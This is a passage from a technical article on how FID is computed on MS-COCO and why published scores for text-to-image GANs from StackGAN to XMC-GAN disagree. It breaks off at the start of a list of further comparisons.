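# MS-COCO FID scores of text-to-image models from StackGAN to Imagen and Parti, and whether 2021–2022 broke the trend

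## How FID on MS-COCO is computed and what "zero-shot" changes

Text-to-image generation is the task of producing an image from a written caption. Most systems since 2016 belong to one of three families. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, starting from the caption. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the caption, until an image remains.

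Papers on all three model families report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on captions from the MS-COCO dataset, where lower is better. FID fell from 74 for StackGAN, a GAN from 2016, to about 7 for Google's Imagen and Parti in 2022. In 2021, developers of the leading models stopped training them on COCO and began to score them "zero-shot", on a dataset the models had not trained on. Did the 2021 and 2022 scores continue the earlier rate of improvement, or did they jump ahead by an amount that would have taken extra years at that rate? How much does the answer depend on the switch to zero-shot scoring, which changed what FID measures?

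MS-COCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context) is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Its 2014 release has about 80,000 training images and 40,000 validation images, each with five short captions written by people, such as "A rusted pink fire hydrant in the grass."

### The formula

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID in a paper that was mostly about something else, a way of stabilising GAN training. The older metric, the Inception Score, uses generated images only, and they wanted one that brings in real images as well. Their method passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the output of its last pooling layer, which is 2,048 numbers per image. These numbers (the "features") respond to visual content such as textures, shapes and objects. The method then summarises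 each of the two sets of images, generated and real, by the mean and the covariance of its features, and measures how far apart the summaries are:

FID = ||m − m_r||² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated images' features, and m_r and C_r are those of the reference set of real images. The term ||m − m_r||² is the squared distance between the two means. It is large when generated images differ from real ones on average, for example by being blurrier or containing fewer people. The trace, Tr, sums the diagonal of a matrix that compares the spread of the two sets, and it is zero when C and C_r are equal. If both sets of features were Gaussian, the result would be exactly the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them, which is the least average squared distance the points of one set would have to move to match the other. Real features are not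 exactly Gaussian. Heusel and colleagues assumed a Gaussian because it is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance, so it adds no further assumptions. As a result, two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero even if they differ in other ways.

With a single feature, the formula shrinks to (m − m_r)² + (s − s_r)², where s is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature measures how much green a picture contains. Real photographs have mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and generated ones have mean 12 and standard deviation 2. The means contribute (12 − 10)² = 4. The standard deviations contribute (2 − 3)² = 1, which equals 4 + 9 − 2√(4 × 9) in the full formula, so the FID is 5.

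A generator that lacks variety gets a higher FID even when every image it produces is good. Suppose real street photographs come in three equally common kinds: bare streets with a green value of 2, streets with trees at 5, and streets beside a lawn at 8. Their mean is 5 and their variance is 6. A generator that produces all three kinds in equal numbers scores 0. Another produces only streets with trees, all flawless and all with a value of exactly 5. Its mean is correct, so the first term is 0. Its variance is 0, so the second term is 0 + 6 − 0 = 6. The whole score of 6 comes from the missing bare streets and lawns. GANs are prone to this fault, which Heusel and colleagues call mode collapsing.

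The covariance matrices also capture which features occur together. Suppose two features, such as umbrellas and wet pavement, each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 in real photographs. If a generator matches both averages and variances but draws umbrellas regardless of whether the pavement is wet, so that the correlation is 0, its FID on these two features is about 0.42.

The FID formula does not include the captions. Randomly shuffling the generated images among the captions would leave the FID unchanged, so a low score on COCO is not direct evidence that each image fits its caption. It is only indirect evidence, because a model that ignored captions would have trouble producing the right mix of scenes.

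### FID-30K step by step

The usual version of the test on COCO has the name FID-30K, after the number of generated images. An evaluator proceeds as follows.

1. Sample 30,000 captions from the COCO 2014 validation set, commonly one of the five captions for each of 30,000 photographs.
2. Generate one image per caption at 256×256 pixels, or shrink larger outputs to that size.
3. Enlarge each image to 299×299, the input size of Inception-v3, run the network and keep the 2,048 features.
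4. Compute the mean (2,048 numbers) and the covariance (a 2,048 by 2,048 table) over all 30,000 images.
5. Do the same for the reference set, which consists of real photographs from the validation set, or load statistics that somebody else has already computed.
6. Put the two means and two covariances into the formula.

This differs from the original procedure, in which Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with the whole training set. It also leaves many details unspecified.

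### Choices that move the score

Evaluators use COCO's validation photographs as the reference set but differ on which ones they include. *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hinz et al., 2019), which introduced OP-GAN, used the full validation set and noted that others used only the photographs that match the sampled captions. Recent papers still differ in this way. *Multi-student Diffusion Distillation for Better One-step Generators* (2024) compares 30,000 generated images with all 40,504 validation photographs, while *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) compares them with the 30,000 sampled photographs, center-cropped to a square. *ROAD* (2026) compares 10,000 generated images with their 10,000 real counterparts, so its score is not FID-30K. Using only the matching photographs should lower the score a little, because they show exactly the scenes the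 captions describe, but the smaller set also has noisier statistics, which should raise it.

This noise makes FID from a finite sample too high on average. Even if a generator's true mean and covariance equalled those of the real photographs, the mean of a finite sample from it would be slightly off, and because the formula squares the errors, they add up instead of cancelling. The effect is negligible for a single feature at 30,000 images, but the mean contributes an error for every feature and the covariance contributes one for every pair, and 2,048 features make about two million pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for Gaussian data the worst-case bias of the standard calculation grows as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images. Keeping the error constant therefore takes on the order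 of d² images, and d² is about 4.2 million for Inception features. This is a worst case and ignores constants, so it doesn't show that 30,000 images is 140 times too few. Still, in their tests on ImageNet generators, the standard estimate sometimes stayed noticeably above the corrected ones even at 300,000 images.

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the bias in FID differs between models even at a fixed sample size. The bias is close to K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K is a constant that differs from one generator to the next. Plotting FID against 1/N for several GANs gave straight lines with very different slopes, and two GANs with identical architecture, trained separately, swapped rank as N changed. The paper proposes extending the line to 1/N = 0 and reporting the value there. A simple version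 computes FID on one third and on two thirds of the images, doubles the two-thirds value and subtracts the one-third value, which cancels the K/N term. The customary FID-30K has no such correction.

Chong and Forsyth conclude that all comparisons using FID as usually computed are unreliable. That seems too strong for the COCO series, where FID fell from 74 to 7. This drop is far larger than any plausible difference in bias at 30,000 images, since real photographs, which are subject to the same bias, score 6.09 or less. The warning does apply to models whose scores differ by only a few tenths of a point.

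Resizing or compressing images can change their FID. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) used different software to shrink the same real photographs of faces from 1,024 pixels wide to 299. The FID between the resulting sets should have been 0, but it was about 4.3 between a method that blurs properly before shrinking and the default methods in the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID. The defaults skip the blurring and leave jagged artefacts, which affect Inception's features. Saving real 256-pixel face images as JPEG files at a common quality setting produced an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, though a person can hardly tell them apart. For a GAN trained on JPEG photographs of churches, compressing the generated images lowered the FID from 4.00 to 3.48 with no change to the model.

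FID scores also depend on the code that extracts the features, so the safest way to compare models is to score them all with the same code. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov et al., 2021) did this for OpenAI's autoregressive model DALL-E and three GANs, using the code released for one of those GANs. Tables that copy scores from earlier papers mix protocols, which is one reason the literature gives conflicting scores for the same GAN.

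For some later models, the sampling setting that affects FID most is the guidance weight. With guidance, the model makes two predictions at each step, one with the caption and one without it. It then moves from the uncaptioned prediction towards the captioned one, and past it, by a chosen factor. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary captioned prediction. Higher weights give images that match the caption more closely and vary less. *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) reports that guidance lowered the FID of Meta's autoregressive model from 14.45 to 7.55, after some fine-tuning in which the model was trained to generate without a caption. The next version doubled the resolution to 512 pixels and added a training loss aimed at salient objects. Its FID rose to 8.70, yet human raters preferred its images for quality in 62% of comparisons. A one-point difference in FID in this range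 is therefore weak evidence of which images people would prefer.

Since all these settings are easy to change once a model exists, a published FID is often the best of several attempts. ROAD's developers report that they evaluated the model every 500 training steps and kept the version with the lowest FID.

### COCO-trained and zero-shot scores

A COCO-trained score is the FID of a model trained on COCO's training images and captions, either from the start or through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). A zero-shot score is the FID of a model not trained on COCO's training set. Both scores use the same captions, reference photographs and formula.

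A model described as zero-shot on COCO may still have trained on some COCO data. DALL-E trained on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet, which included about 21% of the COCO validation images but none of their captions. The datasets overlap because both drew on the same large photo archive. Ramesh and colleagues recomputed the scores without those images and found no significant change. Make-A-Scene is less clear. Gafni and colleagues report one score for a model trained with COCO and one for a model trained without it. But they also list COCO among the data for the tokenizers, the networks that translate between images and tokens, so "without" seems to apply only to the main model.

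A COCO-trained model has an advantage on FID because its training photographs and the reference photographs are samples of the same collection, with the same kinds of subject, amateur framing and file format. The model is therefore trained to match a distribution with almost exactly the mean and covariance used to score it. The caption about the fire hydrant, for example, doesn't specify a snapshot, a studio photograph or a watercolour, but a COCO-trained model has learned to always produce a snapshot. A zero-shot model may produce a sharp, well-lit studio picture of a rusted pink hydrant in grass, and every such picture moves the mean of its outputs away from COCO's.

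FID measures how close a set of images is to a particular reference collection, and image quality affects the score only through that closeness. An experiment in the original FID paper supports this, although it did not involve captions. Heusel and colleagues replaced a quarter, then half, then three quarters of a set of celebrity portraits with ImageNet photographs of other subjects. The FID rose at every step, even though all the images were real photographs.

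Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion makes the same argument about its own zero-shot score of 18.74. Of its 36 million training pairs, 27 million have long captions, averaging 100 tokens against COCO's 17, and another part of the data is mainly stylised art. The paper argues that both differences probably raised its FID. This explanation favours the paper's own model, and the paper doesn't measure how many points the differences added, but it is hard to dispute that they would raise the score.

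### What real photographs score

If the reference set is a sample of real photographs, a second sample from the same collection should score close to the best FID one can expect. Two papers computed this score for COCO and got different results.

Hinz and colleagues drew 30,000 images from the training set three times, compared each sample with the statistics of the validation set, and got an FID of 6.09 ± 0.05. Gafni and colleagues compared subsets of the training and validation images and got 2.47, which they call a "loose practical lower-bound"; the results table in the Parti paper has the same figure. Neither group explains the gap of 3.6 points, and Gafni and colleagues don't state how many photographs they used or how they resized them.

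Chance does not explain the gap between 6.09 and 2.47, since the three draws by Hinz and colleagues differed by only a few hundredths. A larger sample would lower the score, but probably not to 2.47. If the whole 6.09 were sampling bias and the 1/N rule held for both sets of photographs, using all 80,000 or so training images instead of 30,000 would lower the score to about 3.9. If part of the 6.09 has another source, the drop would be smaller.

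Resizing is the more likely cause. Parmar and colleagues measured an FID of 4.3 between two copies of the same photographs resized differently, which is more than the whole gap. Such a mismatch arises easily when an evaluator loads precomputed reference statistics, which circulate for COCO, and processes the other images with different software. But Parmar and colleagues used large portraits shrunk more than threefold. COCO's smaller photographs need less shrinking, so the effect on COCO may well be weaker. Hinz and colleagues do not say how they resized the photographs for this test, and the cause remains unproven.

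The discrepancy matters most for the lowest scores. A model with an FID of 7 is less than one point above the floor set by real photographs if that floor is 6.09, but about 4.5 points above it if the floor is 2.47. The right floor depends on the protocol used to compute the model's score, so subtracting either number from a score produced by different code is unreliable.

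## GANs trained on COCO, 2016–2020: StackGAN to DF-GAN

The early models in the series are GANs trained on COCO's own training set of about 80,000 captioned photographs. The main ones are StackGAN, AttnGAN, DM-GAN, Obj-GAN, OP-GAN and DF-GAN, which differ mostly in how the caption influences the picture.

### What each model added

StackGAN (December 2016) produces an image in two stages, because GANs at the time usually failed to learn 256×256 images directly. The first stage turns the caption and random noise into a 64×64 picture with rough shapes and colours. The second stage takes this picture and the caption, corrects mistakes, adds detail and outputs a 256×256 image. StackGAN summarises the whole caption in a single vector, then gives each stage a sample from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on that vector. Each caption therefore gives many slightly different inputs, which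 helps when there are few captions to learn from.

*StackGAN++* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) tested these parts on a dataset of bird photographs with the Inception Score, where higher is better. The full model scored 3.70. Withholding the caption from the second stage lowered the score to 3.45, and removing the random sampling lowered it to 3.31. A first-stage network that generated 256×256 images alone, without the sampling, scored 2.48 and repeatedly produced the same implausible image for a given caption. The paper also introduced a successor, StackGAN-v2, which trains generators for 64, 128 and 256 pixels jointly instead of one after the other.

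In StackGAN, every part of the image depends on the same sentence vector. AttnGAN (November 2017) also uses the individual words. It generates the image at 64, 128 and 256 pixels, and at each enlargement it computes a separate mixture of the caption's words for every region. To get the mixture, it takes the dot product of the region's feature vector with each word's, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. For example, if a region near the bottom edge has dot products of 1, 0, 2 and 3 with the words of "sheep on green grass", the weights are about 0.09, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.64, so the network draws that region mainly from "grass" and "green". AttnGAN also adds a training loss based on a separate network that measures word by word how well an image fits its caption.

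This scheme is weak because the region's features come from the rough first image. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training*, point out that the first image usually has a sensible layout on simple datasets such as birds, but often not on COCO. A region can then match the wrong word, and the network fills it with that word's texture. They suggest that this is why AttnGAN's COCO images contain realistic patches of snow or people in a scene that makes no sense overall.

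DM-GAN, which Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *DM-GAN*, introduced, is another attempt to recover from a bad first image. Its refinement step works through a small memory with one slot per word:

1. For each word, the network computes a gate between 0 and 1 from the word and the average features of the current image. The slot holds the word's features in proportion to the gate and the image's features for the remainder.
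2. Each position in the image gets a softmax-weighted mixture of the slots, much as in AttnGAN.
3. A second gate combines this mixture with the position's old features. At a gate value of 0.8, the new features are 80% memory and 20% old image.

AttnGAN uses the same word features at every refinement step, while DM-GAN's memory changes with the image. DM-GAN refines the image twice, first to 128×128 pixels and then to 256×256, because a third refinement would not fit in the developers' GPU memory.

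Two other GANs use more of COCO than its captions. COCO also includes a labelled box around each object, and Obj-GAN (Li et al.) learns to predict a layout of labelled boxes and object shapes from the caption before generating an image. Inside each box, it uses the object's label to select the relevant caption words, so a bad first image can't affect the selection. An additional discriminator checks whether each box contains a realistic object of the right kind.

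*Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* introduces OP-GAN, which adds "object pathways" to AttnGAN. For each object in turn, such as the person and the phone in "a person holding a cell phone", the generator produces a small block of features from the object's label, the caption and noise, and places it in the object's bounding box on an empty canvas. It then adds up the blocks and merges them with a second stream that covers the background. The generator does this at three resolutions, and each of the three discriminators also has an object pathway. At test time, the box-predicting network from Obj-GAN supplies the boxes, so OP-GAN's only input from COCO's validation data is the caption.

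DF-GAN, first posted in August 2020, replaces the stacked generators with a single generator that produces 256×256 images directly, and it uses one discriminator. The caption is again a single sentence vector, which small networks turn into a scale and a shift for every feature channel at each resolution. A penalty smooths the discriminator's output around real photographs with matching captions. The discriminator outputs a single score for image and caption together, whereas AttnGAN and DM-GAN train on separate scores for realism and for how well the image matches the caption.

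The DF-GAN paper measured the effect of each change on the bird dataset. Switching from a stacked baseline to a single stage lowered FID from 51.34 to 43.45. The penalty then lowered it to 32.52, the single verdict to 23.16 and the scale-and-shift blocks to 18.84. Attaching the noise to the sentence vector and resampling extreme noise values together lowered it to 14.81, though either one alone made it slightly worse. More than half of the total gain came from the penalty and the single verdict, which are both changes to the discriminator. There is no such breakdown for COCO.

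### Scores computed after the fact

FID was introduced in 2017, a year after StackGAN. StackGAN's usual score of 74.05 comes from the StackGAN++ paper, though probably not from its first version, which appeared in October 2017 and used the Inception Score and human rankings. The FID scores are in a later revision, which cites a 2018 conference paper.

The same revision reports a second COCO FID for StackGAN, 33.88. Zhang and colleagues computed it after shrinking the images to 64×64, to compare StackGAN fairly with an older GAN that only produced images of that size and scored 60.62. At equal size StackGAN is much better than the older model, although its full-size score of 74.05 looks worse. Shrinking lowers FID almost automatically because it discards the fine detail in which generated images differ most from photographs. The later GANs all produce 256×256 images, so 74.05 is the right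 starting point for the series. Starting from 33.88 would make it look as if there was almost no progress between StackGAN and AttnGAN.

StackGAN-v2 scored an FID of 81.59 on COCO, worse than the original StackGAN, though it did better on most other datasets. Human raters also slightly preferred the original's COCO images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse COCO results to joint training, which converges less easily on complex scenes.

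AttnGAN's FID is also retrospective. Zhu and colleagues computed it from images they generated with the released weights, and later papers copied their figure of 35.49. Those weights may be a little weaker than the model in the AttnGAN paper. Two groups who ran them got Inception Scores of 23.79 and 23.61 on COCO, while the paper reported 25.89. If the original model also had a better FID, 35.49 somewhat overstates the gap between AttnGAN and later models.

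### One model, several scores

Papers report different FID scores for most of these GANs, and the gap is often larger than the improvement a new model claimed. The scores from Ramesh and colleagues are approximate because they seem to come from a chart in the DALL-E paper, which compares models scored with the same code.

| Model | Score from its own developers | Hinz and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues | Others |
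|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | none | 33.10 | about 35.2 | 35.49 (Zhu and colleagues), 28.76 (Li and colleagues) |
| DM-GAN | 32.64 | 27.34 | about 26.0 | |
| Obj-GAN | 25.64 | 36.52 | | |
| OP-GAN | 24.70 | | | |
| DF-GAN | 21.42, later 19.32 | | about 26.0 | |

The AttnGAN scores of 28.76, 33.10 and 35.49 all come from the same released weights. Li and colleagues and Hinz and colleagues also got nearly the same Inception Score from these weights, so their images must have been very similar. The difference of more than four points between their FIDs comes from how they calculated FID.

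The choice of reference set probably explains a small part of the four-point difference, and differences in resizing or feature-extraction code could explain the rest. Hinz and colleagues use the full validation set, and they name Li and colleagues as a group that uses only the photographs belonging to the sampled captions, which can lower the score. Those 30,000 photographs are about three quarters of the validation set, so their statistics should be close to those of the whole. Even 30,000 training photographs, none of which is in the validation set, have an FID of only 6.09 against it. Li and colleagues also write that they computed their metrics for the full validation set, which would make the two reference sets nearly identical.

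DM-GAN's released model, by contrast, seems to be better than the one in the paper. Hinz and colleagues measured an Inception Score of 32.32 for the released weights, against 30.49 in the DM-GAN paper, and a caption-matching score of 91.87 against 88.56. The DALL-E comparison supports this. Its FID for AttnGAN is within about 0.3 of the one Zhu and colleagues reported, so the two protocols seem to be close, but its FID for DM-GAN is more than six points lower than theirs. The released model's FID is therefore probably better than the familiar 32.64.

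Obj-GAN's FID, by contrast, rose from the 25.64 that Li and colleagues reported to 36.52 when Hinz and colleagues tested the released weights, which is worse than AttnGAN's. The Inception Score also worsened, from 30.29 to 24.09, so the released weights may not be those of the best model in the paper. Li and colleagues claim an 11% improvement over the previous best, based on their own figure of 28.76 for AttnGAN. Against the 35.49 that most later papers quote, the improvement would be 28%.

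The most consequential discrepancy is in DF-GAN's scores. The model's developers compare their FID of 21.42 with Zhu and colleagues' scores of 35.49 for AttnGAN and 32.64 for DM-GAN, which gives DF-GAN an 11-point lead over DM-GAN. In the DALL-E comparison, the two are tied at about 26.0. Timing may partly explain the difference. The version of the DF-GAN paper that reports 21.42 cites the DALL-E paper, from February 2021, and another paper from March 2021, so it came after the August 2020 version. Ramesh and colleagues must have tested an earlier DF-GAN, which may have been a weaker model. The score of 19.32 is later still, from the version published at CVPR 2022.

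A chart that puts DF-GAN's FID of 21.42 at August 2020 probably dates the score at least seven months too early, unless the paper's first version already contained it. About 26.0 is the safer figure for 2020.

The disagreements in the table range from about 7 to 11 points. StackGAN's 74.05 is more than 38 points above every score for AttnGAN, so the first big drop in the series is secure, but the order of the 2019 and 2020 models is much less certain.

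### Why researchers stopped relying on the Inception Score

Most papers before 2019 ranked models by the Inception Score, and many didn't report FID. The score is exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]), where p(y|x) is the Inception network's distribution over object classes for image x and p(y) is the average of that distribution over all images. It is high when the network confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes.

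On COCO, a generator could get a higher Inception Score than real photographs while ignoring its captions. If it produced only 35 pictures in equal numbers, each a perfect example of a different class, the KL term would be ln 35 for every image and the score would be exactly 35. Hinz and colleagues measured 34.88 for real COCO photographs. Real photographs score low because many show several objects, often away from the centre, while the Inception network was trained on ImageNet, where a typical image has one object in the middle. The network spreads its probability over many classes for such a photograph, or puts quite different scenes in the same class.

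Published models had already reached this level. SD-GAN reported an Inception Score of 35.69, slightly above that of real photographs, while the GANs that Hinz and colleagues tested were still far behind real photographs on FID. Li and colleagues found that the Inception Score can saturate or overfit. When they trained Obj-GAN for ten more epochs with a batch size of 64 instead of 16, its Inception Score rose from 27.37 to 30.29, but its FID only fell from 25.85 to 25.64. They think the larger batch strengthened the caption-matching loss, which helps the Inception Score without making the images closer to real ones.

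The Inception Score also ranks models differently than people do. In a user study, Hinz and colleagues found it the least predictive of human judgements among the metrics they compared. DM-GAN beats OP-GAN on Inception Score, 32.32 to 27.88, but OP-GAN does better on FID and on the detection of captioned objects. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that, on photographs of bedrooms, churches and cats, the Inception Score contradicted human rankings while FID agreed with them. The DF-GAN paper leaves the Inception Score out of its COCO results.

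FID still has some of the underlying problem because it uses features from the same ImageNet-trained network, but the generator with 35 pictures would get a terrible FID for its lack of variety.

### The series under one protocol

The cleanest comparison of these GANs is by Hinz and colleagues, who scored every model the same way. They also ran an object detector on the generated images to check whether an object named in the caption appeared.

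| Images | FID | Images in which the detector found the captioned object |
|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 33.10 | 39% |
| DM-GAN | 27.34 | 48% |
| OP-GAN (best model) | 24.70 | 50% |
| Real photographs | 6.09 | 81% |

The detector doesn't use the Inception network, and it ranks the three GANs in the same order as FID, which is some reassurance that the FID gains are real. From AttnGAN to OP-GAN, the models closed about 31% of the gap to real photographs on FID and about 27% on detection.

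The 5.8-point improvement from AttnGAN to DM-GAN is reliable, since repeated sampling from the same weights moved each score by only about 0.1. OP-GAN's lead over DM-GAN is less certain, because 24.70 is the score of its best model. Hinz and colleagues trained OP-GAN three times and got an average of 25.80, with a standard deviation of 1.01. A variant without one of its training losses averaged 24.94, so that loss did not measurably help FID. AttnGAN and DM-GAN each have a single released model, presumably also from a good run, so comparing them with OP-GAN's best model is reasonable. But OP-GAN's 2.6-point lead over DM-GAN is not large when retraining OP-GAN can move its score by a point.

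OP-GAN also learned from COCO's object boxes, which AttnGAN and DM-GAN did not use. Seshadri and Ravindran (2021), in *Multi-Tailed, Multi-Headed, Spatial Dynamic Memory Refined Text-to-Image Synthesis*, call this a "significantly easier problem setting" and compare their own GAN only with models that learn from images and captions alone. Among the models of that kind that Hinz and colleagues tested, DM-GAN had the best FID, 27.34. Boxes do not guarantee a good FID, since Obj-GAN also had them and scored 36.52 in the same test. But OP-GAN depends on them heavily. When Hinz and colleagues gave it no objects at test time, its average FID rose from 25.80 to 45.79.

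## XMC-GAN: from 24.70 to 9.33 in January 2021

In January 2021, *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Koh and colleagues) introduced XMC-GAN, a Google Research model that used no object boxes. The paper reported an FID of 9.33 on COCO, compared with 24.70 for OP-GAN, the previous best. That is a fall of 62%, proportionally larger than the fall from StackGAN's 74.05 to AttnGAN's 35.49. The generator resembles earlier designs, and most of the gain came from the training losses.

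### A generator with one stage

XMC-GAN turns a caption into a 256×256 image in a single pass:

1. BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of English text, converts the caption into one vector for the whole sentence and one for each word.
2. The generator joins the sentence vector to random noise and expands the result into a 4×4 grid of features.
3. It doubles the grid six times, up to 256×256. At each doubling it adjusts the features with a scale and a shift, as DF-GAN does, and it computes both from the sentence and the noise.
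4. From the 32×32 grid onwards, each region also gets its own weighted mixture of the caption's words, as in AttnGAN, and this mixture helps to set the region's scale and shift.

The paper calls the fourth step attentional self-modulation. In a smaller version of the network, adding the word mixtures lowered FID from 13.59 to 11.93.

### Losses that compare an image with other captions

A contrastive loss rewards the generator for an image that fits its own caption better than it fits the other captions in the training batch. For image i in a batch of M images, the sentence loss is

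L = −ln [ exp(cos(xᵢ, sᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(xᵢ, sⱼ)/τ) ]

Here xᵢ is a vector that summarises the image, sⱼ is the vector of caption j, cos is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for the image.

Suppose a batch has four captions and τ = 0.1. If an image of a bus has a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the others, the probability of the correct caption is about 0.93 and the loss is 0.07. If the similarity to the second caption, about a train, rises to 0.5 as well, the probability drops to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.71. The generator can lower the loss by making the image more like a bus or less like a train.

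The loss also discourages a generator from producing the same picture for every caption. XMC-GAN trains on batches of 256, and a generator that did this could not get the average loss below ln 256, about 5.5, which is the loss from random guessing. FID also gets worse when the pictures lack variety.

XMC-GAN applies this idea to three kinds of pair:

- **Sentence and image.** This is the loss above.
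- **Word and region.** The discriminator divides the image into a 16×16 grid. For each word, the loss mixes the regions most similar to it and measures how close the mixture is to the word. It combines the results into one similarity between image and caption, which replaces the cosine in the formula. Nobody has to label which region shows which object.
- **Image and image.** A real photograph should be closer to the picture generated from its own caption than to pictures generated from other captions. XMC-GAN computes this loss twice, once with features from the discriminator and once with features from VGG-19, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

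AttnGAN had a similar word-matching loss, but its developers trained the matching network beforehand and used it only to guide the generator. In XMC-GAN, the discriminator does the matching while it learns to tell real images from generated ones. It learns the matching only from real photographs and their captions, because generated images are often unrecognisable early in training and would lead it to learn the wrong associations.

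FID was 34.70 with the contrastive losses on the generator alone, 26.63 with them on the discriminator alone, and 11.34 with them on both. Zhang, Koh and colleagues think the extra contrastive task gives the discriminator more robust features, which makes mode collapse less likely and removes the need for several stages.

### What each loss contributed

The paper measured the effect of each loss on a narrower network, with 64 base channels instead of the full model's 96. The last column gives the share of images in which an object detector found the captioned object.

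| Contrastive losses | FID | Object found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.28 | 26% |
| Image–image (VGG) | 39.58 | 35% |
| Image–image (discriminator) | 29.71 | 31% |
| Word–region | 24.38 | 39% |
| Sentence–image | 19.25 | 45% |
| Sentence–image and word–region | 14.25 | 52% |
| Both of these and image–image (VGG) | 11.12 | 59% |
| All four | 11.93 | 60% |

The sentence loss alone halves FID, bringing it below OP-GAN's. The word loss then lowers it by another 5 points, and the image–image losses by 2 or 3 more. The paper concludes that every contrastive loss improves every metric, but the VGG loss on its own made FID slightly worse, at 39.58.

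A more common way to use VGG is to penalise the squared difference between the features of a generated image and those of the real photograph with the same caption. This gave an FID of 52.86, far worse than training without the loss. A caption doesn't specify most of a photograph's details, so penalising every difference from one photograph probably pushes the generator towards a bland average. The contrastive loss only requires the generated image to match that photograph more closely than other images in the batch do.

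Small differences in the table mean little. The paper reports 11.93 for the small model with all four losses and, in a separate test, 11.34 for what looks like the same model. The 0.8-point difference between the last two rows could therefore be noise.

Better matching also did not always produce better images. With two extra layers between the discriminator's features and the contrastive loss, the discriminator matched 89% of generated images to their captions, up from 77%, but FID worsened from 12.61 to 19.42. The researchers guess that the discriminator became too specialised in matching and gave the generator a poorer signal about realism.

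XMC-GAN also had a long training run, 1,000 epochs at a batch size of 256. Later in 2021, Seshadri and Ravindran trained their own COCO model on one GPU for 210 epochs at a batch size of 20, which took about 41 days at 4.7 hours per epoch. Without the contrastive losses, XMC-GAN scored 39.28, behind most earlier GANs, so a large training run and BERT were not enough by themselves. But a larger batch gives the contrastive losses more wrong captions to compare against, so a group with one GPU might have gained much less from the same method. The paper doesn't test this, because it doesn't vary the batch size.

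### The human study

Google also asked people to compare the images, a test that doesn't depend on FID. The researchers picked 1,000 captions at random and showed annotators four images for each, from XMC-GAN, OP-GAN, SD-GAN and CP-GAN, another recent GAN. The images appeared in random order without model names. Five annotators per caption ranked them for realism and, separately, for how well they matched the text.

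XMC-GAN came first in 77.3% of the realism rankings and 74.1% of the text-match rankings, where chance would give 25%. OP-GAN had the next-highest share of first places, with 9.9% for realism and 9.7% for text match. With about 5,000 rankings per question, sampling error is too small to matter. The study did not include DM-GAN or DF-GAN, but neither had a clear lead over OP-GAN at the time.

CP-GAN's results show why the human rankings and FID are more useful here than the other automatic metrics. Its Inception Score of 52.73 is far above the 34.88 of real photographs, and the detector found the captioned object in 85% of its images, against 81% for real photographs. But its FID was 55.82, and SD-GAN and CP-GAN together took only about 13% of the first places for realism. When the researchers changed the random noise and kept the caption fixed, XMC-GAN varied the viewpoint and composition,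 while CP-GAN produced almost the same picture each time, which neither the Inception Score nor the detector penalises.

XMC-GAN also led on R-precision, which measures how often a separate network can pick out the right caption for a generated image. Earlier papers used AttnGAN's matching network for this, but many models had trained against it and so scored higher than real photographs. Zhang, Koh and colleagues switched to a network trained on other data. XMC-GAN scored 71.0, against 49.8 for OP-GAN and 69.4 for real photographs, which suggests that this version of the metric also has little room left to show improvement.

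### Is 9.33 comparable with 24.70?

Both scores are FID-30K. OP-GAN's 24.70 uses the full validation set as its reference. The XMC-GAN paper doesn't state its reference set, but the choice of set probably matters little. XMC-GAN's 9.33 comes from the training checkpoint with the best FID on the validation set, which biases it slightly low. OP-GAN's score is similarly biased because it is the best of three training runs.

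The FID code is a bigger problem. Seshadri and Ravindran report that the 9.33 comes from an unofficial PyTorch version of FID, which uses different Inception weights from the official TensorFlow version, and that scores from the two are not comparable. They could not recompute XMC-GAN's score because Google had not released the model. The XMC-GAN paper is consistent with this account. According to a footnote, all the ablation scores come from metrics re-implemented in TensorFlow, which implies that the headline score does not. The drop from 11.93 to 9.33 may therefore reflect the change of code as well as the wider network.

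The choice of FID code also explains much of the disagreement over AttnGAN. According to Seshadri and Ravindran, Li and colleagues used the TensorFlow code and Zhu and colleagues the PyTorch code. When Seshadri and Ravindran scored the released AttnGAN in TensorFlow, they got 29.53, close to Li and colleagues' 28.76 and about six points below Zhu and colleagues' 35.49. Their score for DM-GAN, 24.24, was also lower than other groups had reported. But their score for DF-GAN was 33.29, far above the 21.42 its developers report, so no fixed correction can convert between the two kinds of score.

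The weights may not be the cause of the gap. The documentation for one PyTorch implementation of FID, reposted as AlphaNeural's *python fid*, describes weights identical to the official ones and a difference of only 0.08 points on a test set. Papers may have used different PyTorch implementations, or the gap may come from resizing.

Three other comparisons suggest that the step is real whatever the code:

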